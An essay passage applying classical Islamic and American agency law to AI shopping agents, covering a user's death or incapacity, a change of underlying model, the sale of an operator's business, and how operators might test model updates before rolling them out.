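Article 1527 of the Mejelle discharges an agent when his principal dies, unless a third party's rights depend on the agent, and doesn't mention notice. LibreTexts' *Termination of Agency Relationship* states the traditional American rule that death ends the agency even if the other party doesn't know about it. If a user dies on Monday and her app reorders groceries on Thursday, her estate could refuse to pay under that rule, and the loss would fall on an operator that had no way of knowing she had died.

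That is harsh on a human agent, but an operator with many customers can expect some to die each year and plan for it. It could ask users to renew standing orders every few months, and accept cancellations from relatives who show proof of death. Money the app still holds should go to the estate. The Mejelle has a similar rule for someone carrying a payment to a creditor when the sender is known to have died.

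Illness is harder, because the user may recover. According to Alizadeh, Hanafis end an agency mainly for permanent insanity and disregard a coma, while Shi'i jurists end it for every kind of incapacity. The Hanafi rule is better for someone who is unconscious for a week and needs her rent paid and her cat fed, but worse for someone with slowly advancing dementia, whose app may keep filling orders she no longer understands. There is no single date on which she loses capacity, and the app may hold the only evidence of it, such as three orders for the same laptop.

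### A new model under the same name

Under Article 1529, an agent's heirs don't take his place when he dies, because the principal trusted him and his heirs may lack his judgment. This reasoning might suggest that an agency also ends whenever an operator replaces the AI agent's model.

Replacing the model does not formally end the contract, because the operator is the agent and the model is only its equipment. Under the Malaysian policy, even a human agent's death ends the contract only if it required him to do the work personally. By analogy, a user who cares which model shops for her could make the choice of model a term of the appointment.

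The closer parallel to inheritance is the sale of the operator's business, for example when the operator goes into liquidation and another company buys its app. The buyer, like an heir, shouldn't acquire the user's standing orders and card details along with the brand. The user would need to appoint the buyer as her new agent.

Still, after a change of model, the user can rely on the operator to meet its duties, which haven't changed, but not on her experience with the agent. That experience, perhaps five good purchases since June, was with the old model. A new version may favour a different part of a shop's page, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash, or bargain less well. She may not notice, since the participants in Anthropic's market didn't notice when a weaker model got them worse prices.

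Asking users to consent to every update would be pointless, because updates are frequent and people would soon tap "yes" without reading. The operator could instead run a thousand past requests through the old and new models. If the new model picks much the same laptops at similar prices, the operator doesn't need to tell users. If it spends $50 more on average or starts to favour one shop, the operator should tell users, suspend any permission to buy without approval until they renew it, and let them leave without a cancellation fee.
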